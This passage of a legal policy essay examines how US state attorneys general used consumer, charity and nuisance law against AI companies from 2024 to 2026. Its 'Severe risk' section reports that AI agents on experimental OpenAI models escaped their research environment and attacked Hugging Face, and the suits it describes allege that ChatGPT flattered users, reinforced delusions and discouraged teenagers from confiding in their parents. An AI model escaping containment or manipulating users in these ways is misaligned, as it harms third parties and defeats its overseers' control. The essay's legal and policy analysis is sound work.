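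Szóka and colleagues want Congress to stop states from applying their own consumer laws to AI services that operate nationwide or have many users. AGs would instead sue in federal court under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. They would have to send the FTC their complaint and evidence thirty days before suing, and the FTC could join the case or take it over. Courts would give substantial weight to the FTC's reading of the law.

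Under the proposal from Szóka and colleagues, an AG could get an order to stop a practice and, if Congress allowed it, possibly compensation for consumers. Companies would not face civil penalties for novel practices, because Szóka and colleagues think they should have fair notice first. The proposal would also let the FTC intervene in state investigations, which Szóka and colleagues fear AGs could use to pressure companies over their models' output. Much of this comes from a privacy bill the Obama administration drafted in 2015, but that draft left general state consumer law in place.

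The proposal would address the complaint about fifty sets of rules, and offices with little expertise could rely on federal cases. But such a law would have allowed the FTC to take over the states' case against Google for bypassing browser settings, and the states might never have won their lasting ban. AGs would also inherit the FTC's weaknesses. In *The Federalist's Dilemma*, Razis and Cooper (2025) call the FTC's accomplishments on AI modest, which they attribute mostly to the limits of its legal authority.

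Congress has tried a looser arrangement in consumer finance. *State Enforcement as a Federal Legislative Tool*, by Rohit Chopra and Seth Frotman, describes how it worked while they were director and general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Section 1042 of a 2010 law lets AGs enforce federal consumer finance rules, and a companion section protects state laws from federal preemption. An AG can sue even when the CFPB is already pursuing the same company.

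States led by both parties had brought roughly fifty actions under Section 1042, and the CFPB had joined fifteen of them. Two of the fifty involved every state. Federal claims were especially useful where state law had gaps. For example, Michigan's courts have held that the state's UDAP law exempts many industries, so the state's AG used Section 1042 against an online lender that charged up to 1,505.63 percent interest. A multistate group can also settle shared federal claims once, before one judge, instead of filing separate settlements in each state.

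Chopra and Frotman suggest that Congress could use the same model for AI. However, they had an interest in presenting the model as a success, and fifty actions since 2010 is not many for fifty states. They also acknowledge that AGs may prefer familiar state procedures and expect more deference from state judges. Their evidence therefore supports letting AGs enforce federal law in addition to state law, but not Szóka and colleagues' proposal to have them enforce federal law instead of state law.

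Relying on federal law alone would also give great power to whoever runs the FTC. In July 2026, acting under Trump's executive order, the agency proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* reports that the agency argued that federal law preempts any state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers. The advocacy group EPIC, in its *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026), rejected as false the suggestion that companies might break federal law by complying with state AI laws. Courts may agree with EPIC, since the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Under Szóka's plan, however, courts would have to give the FTC's interpretation substantial weight, and AGs would have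 no state consumer law to rely on instead.

### How far UDAP laws reach frontier risks

Consumer law can apply to AI safety when a company breaks a public promise. The July 2023 article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* makes this argument about the FTC. It appeared four days after the White House announced safety commitments from leading AI companies. An AG could apply the same theory to a safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will test for and control severe risks.

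A hypothetical developer, Northmoor, sells chatbot subscriptions. In its safety framework, Northmoor promises to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon before releasing any model. It then releases a model without running the test and leaves the promise on its website.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) sets out the federal test for deception, which state laws often resemble. The AG would have to show that Northmoor's statement misled consumers or was likely to mislead them, that their interpretation of it was reasonable, and that the statement was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

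The AG should be able to show fairly easily that the statement was false. The AG can use a civil investigative demand to get Northmoor's test records and compare them with the promise, without judging how dangerous the model is. This is easier because Northmoor promised a specific test. If it had promised only to "take appropriate steps," the AG would have to argue about what was appropriate. Northmoor might respond that no reasonable customer would have taken the framework as a guarantee, because it wrote the framework for experts and reserved the right to change it.

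Materiality may be harder to prove. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether Northmoor tested it for weapons risks. The AG would look for advertisements that promoted the product's safety, or for business customers who had asked about the framework. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would help in states that follow its approach. Under this test, the AG would not have to prove that the model had injured anyone.

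Even a win might not make the model safer. A court could order Northmoor to stop misleading people, and Northmoor could comply by deleting the promise. Other developers might respond by promising less.

Suppose that Northmoor never promised to test its models and that nobody has been hurt. The AG could still argue that Northmoor deceived people by omission, because customers assume that a company has tested what it sells. In its 2026 proposal, the FTC similarly says that consumers reasonably expect AI systems not to have secret objectives, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). But the AG would need evidence that ordinary customers have expectations about biological weapons tests and that these expectations affect what they buy.

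The AG could instead argue that releasing the model untested was unfair. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh the harm. The AG could easily show that people can't reasonably avoid a biological attack. But most victims would probably not be Northmoor's customers, so the company might argue that they weren't the "consumers" the law protects.

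The word "likely" is a bigger obstacle. Suppose skipping the test added a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people. Ten expected deaths is a serious harm, but the attack would still be very unlikely. In a 2016 ruling on the medical laboratory LabMD, a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could include low-probability injuries. The AG would also have to estimate that probability, show how much the missing test contributed to it, and weigh the result against the model's benefits to millions of users. Experts disagree about such estimates, and few AG offices have the staff to make them.

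Federal enforcers are unlikely to create helpful precedents soon. The FTC is now less willing to bring cases over "speculative harms" from AI, according to JD Supra's *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*, though it still pursues false claims about what AI can do.

An AG would have a much stronger unfairness case if Northmoor's chatbot had encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves. The AG could point to identifiable victims and records of their conversations, and would not have to show a broken promise. UDAP laws are weakest when a developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company, because no consumer has bought it or seen a claim about it.

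A legislature can partly solve this problem by requiring companies to make the promise. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The framework must also cover models that developers use internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Like California's privacy policy law, SB 53 gives the AG a written statement to hold companies to, but a developer can still choose a weak approach to risk and describe that.

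## What attorneys general have done about AI companies, 2024-2026

Between September 2024 and November 2026, AGs won binding promises from one small AI company and from OpenAI, one of the largest. At least ten states also sued OpenAI, the first in June 2026.

| Matter | Legal basis | States | Timing | Terms won or sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | UDAP law | Texas | Announced September 2024, about three months after Texas launched the initiative behind it | Won: disclosures about accuracy for five years, no penalty |
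| OpenAI's restructuring | Charity law | Delaware, California | One year in Delaware, a year and a half in California | Won: nonprofit control, safety powers, notice to the AGs |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | UDAP law, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Florida | Filed June 1, 2026 | Sought: penalties, damages, an injunction |
| ChatGPT suits | UDAP laws | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Filed October 14, 2026 | Sought: penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT |
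| California's suit against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | California | Filed November 16, 2026, about four months after the incident | Sought: penalties, an injunction, abatement |

### Texas and Pieces

Pieces, the company in Frazier's main example, sold software that summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate," or rate of serious errors, of less than one in 100,000. Texas's AG, Ken Paxton, concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, according to his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024).

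Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance (AVC) that requires it to define any accuracy measure it advertises, explain how it calculates the figure, and tell customers about known risks and limits. Pieces paid nothing, and it told The HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind the agreement after one year (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). It denied wrongdoing and complained that Paxton's announcement had raised doubts about the safety of its products, a subject the AVC does not mention.

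Paxton's office handled the case quickly, probably because the question was narrow. An office that doubts an advertised number can ask the company how it was calculated, which takes much less expertise than testing the software. Even so, Pieces pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to classify such errors, so somebody still had to judge whether the company's method was fair.

The agreement is weaker evidence of norm-setting. A rival could learn from it what to disclose, but also that Pieces had paid no penalty.

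### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Charity law gave the AGs of Delaware and California a say in the plan. Delaware's AG represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets in the state.

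Delaware's AG, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization from October 9, 2024, to October 28, 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's AG, Rob Bonta, said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his investigation took a year and a half. During these inquiries, OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Jennings credits this change to pressure from her and Bonta.

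Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

Bonta also obtained continuing supervision of the company. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), senior company officials must be available to meet with his office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in control of the company. The AG can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense.

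These terms go much further than the Pieces agreement and directly address severe risk. The clause on experts partly meets the objection that the office lacks expertise, since OpenAI pays for the experts. But the clause covers only corporate changes that require notice, not safety incidents. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and a San Francisco court would have to resolve any dispute.

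The AGs had leverage over OpenAI because it had started as a charity and needed them not to object to its restructuring. They did not have to show that it had deceived or injured anyone. Google and Anthropic did not start as charities, so AGs could not have demanded the same terms from them. The deal therefore did little to set norms for OpenAI's rivals.

Bonta also bargained for local benefits. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, and the memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and tax revenue. Dishman's objection applies here. People everywhere had an interest in the safety terms, but one of the two officials negotiating them was also seeking benefits for his own state.

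Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the business was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on it. A year later, the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on board membership. About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's other nine directors also sat on the company's board.

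The campaign also argues that the memorandum requires OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly. No clause directly requires this, though the company must provide staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The AGs secured a committee that can stop a release, but did not specify how many staff it should have.

### Letters, partners and technical staff

AGs also wrote joint letters, which were not legally binding. In August 2025, 44 AGs warned AI companies about chatbots that harm children. In December, more than 40 signed a NAAG letter calling AI "a danger to the public." They told companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI that their chatbots might be breaking state law, according to Bonifield's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*.

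Some changes followed the first letter, but it is hard to attribute them to the letter. In September 2025, Bonta said he was encouraged by a talk with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the company's recent actions, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI had acted after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, and the lawsuit may have influenced the company more than the letter did. The October memorandum included a clause on teenagers, but OpenAI promised only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks to them.

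In November 2025, the AGs of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, set up an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The companies could teach the AGs about the models they build, but they could also influence which risks the AGs study and which remedies they consider practical.

Despite the partnership, 42 AGs were investigating OpenAI in June 2026, and New York's had served it with a subpoena, according to Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The AGs wanted documents on advertising, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and the company's models. This supports Totten's view that companies are unlikely to capture every AG, though it doesn't rule out subtler influence.

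There is little evidence on technical hiring. Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to the blog The Criterion AI. The National Association of Attorneys General sends its members an AI brief, but two of the three items in the August 2026 issue covered how AI is changing legal work. The third summarized a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily. Two months later, eight states made a similar complaint about ChatGPT in court.

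### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. He alleged that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The complaint has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Uthmeier also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could worry executives at other companies more than a fine on OpenAI would.

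Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

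OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." The company will probably argue in court that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output and that the people harmed were already in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

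UDAP laws suit cases like these, and AGs had just used them to win large sums from Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state.

The Meta settlement is also some of the best evidence for norm-setting. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures, though they may not agree. A company that has accepted burdensome terms has a good reason to want its rivals to follow them too, so it may help the AGs spread those terms. OpenAI's call for industry-wide rules suggests that it might do the same.

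The Meta settlement gives less support to the claim about speed. Forty-two AGs took part in the litigation, which began in 2023, and the states needed almost three years to reach a deal. If the OpenAI suits take as long, they will end in 2029, and the companies will have replaced the models in the complaints many times by then.

### Elections and coordination

Six of the eight states that sued in October elected AGs on November 3, less than three weeks later. The timing fits Lemos's argument about ambitious AGs, but an approaching election can't explain why Montana and West Virginia, which had elected their AGs in 2024, filed similar suits on the same day. Nor is an election a reason to think the other six states have weak cases. Florida and California also elected AGs that November. Florida sued five months before the vote and California 13 days after it.

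Party seems to have mattered more here than in Widman's study. The effort is bipartisan, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) says, but Arizona's AG is the only Democrat among the eight. New York's Democratic AG leads the much broader 42-state investigation, so the parties may differ more over when and with whom to sue than over whether OpenAI deserves scrutiny.

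The same-day filings show that the eight offices can coordinate, but state enforcement against OpenAI as a whole looks more like the "swarm" that Cable had called an illusion. By mid-November OpenAI faced suits in ten state courts, and a separate group of 42 states had been investigating it since June. OpenAI may still get a single negotiation, as Meta did and as Citron would expect, but for now it has to answer many offices at once.

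### Severe risk

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it.

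Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). Four months from incident to lawsuit is fast for a case this technical, which supports Citron's claim that AGs can start quickly. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). If he is right, the power to demand documents does not guarantee that an office gets them quickly.

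The suit tests how far general law applies inside a developer's laboratory, where an ordinary UDAP claim is weakest because there are no customers. To get around this, Bonta alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. He also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the community's rights or safety, which doesn't require a customer or a broken promise.

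Bonta also doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack was, since one has already happened. But for the same reason, a win would show only that AGs can act after a dangerous model escapes and harms someone, not that they can stop a developer beforehand. With a severe risk such as a biological weapon, acting after the harm would be too late.

Gifford's objection to lawmaking by settlement is stronger for AI than it was for privacy. Public nuisance is the sort of vague doctrine he had in mind, and a settlement could set national rules for testing AI models that no legislature has voted on.

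Pennsylvania's AG, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI about the same incident. His office's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released," whereas California alleges that the agents should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. This may just be loose wording, but releasing an unsafe product and failing to contain an internal one call for different legal theories and remedies.

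Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office also subpoenaed OpenAI a year after she approved the company's restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The 2025 restructuring terms had not prevented the hack, even though the safety committee has authority over both the development and release of OpenAI's models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for such risks. A large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the AG can sue to collect the penalty. The first page of Bonta's complaint cites unfair competition and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. The statute may still matter to the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other laws.

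SB 53 may not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or is injured. An attack that harmed only computer systems could fail to meet either condition.

New York's RAISE Act gives the state's AG similar powers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As signed, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York's AG could not have used it against OpenAI in 2026.

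The October suits also address severe risk. Besides changes to ChatGPT, some of the states want courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. This request has little to do with the harms the states describe, which come from a product that people already use. A judge would also have to decide when a model's values are good enough, and AI researchers have no agreed test for that. The demand may be more useful to the states in bargaining than as a court order.

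### Federal action over the same period

A week after Paxton announced the Pieces settlement, the FTC announced five actions over deceptive AI claims and uses, including one against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, under new leadership. The Pieces agreement may end early too, but a change of president cannot reverse the policies of fifty AGs at once.

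On October 14, 2026, the day the eight states sued, the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. California had served its own subpoena about two weeks earlier and was in court a month later. The states therefore acted slightly before the FTC, whereas in the case over Google's browser settings the FTC settled first. All ten state suits are against OpenAI, while the FTC's inquiry also covers Anthropic, so OpenAI's request for rules that also bind its competitors is reasonable.

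In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Statutes written for AI, such as Colorado's, are the obvious targets. The suits against OpenAI rest mostly on consumer and nuisance law, and the federal government would find it harder to attack that law as AI regulation because it applies to every industry. So the existing laws that Frazier recommended using may also be safer from preemption.
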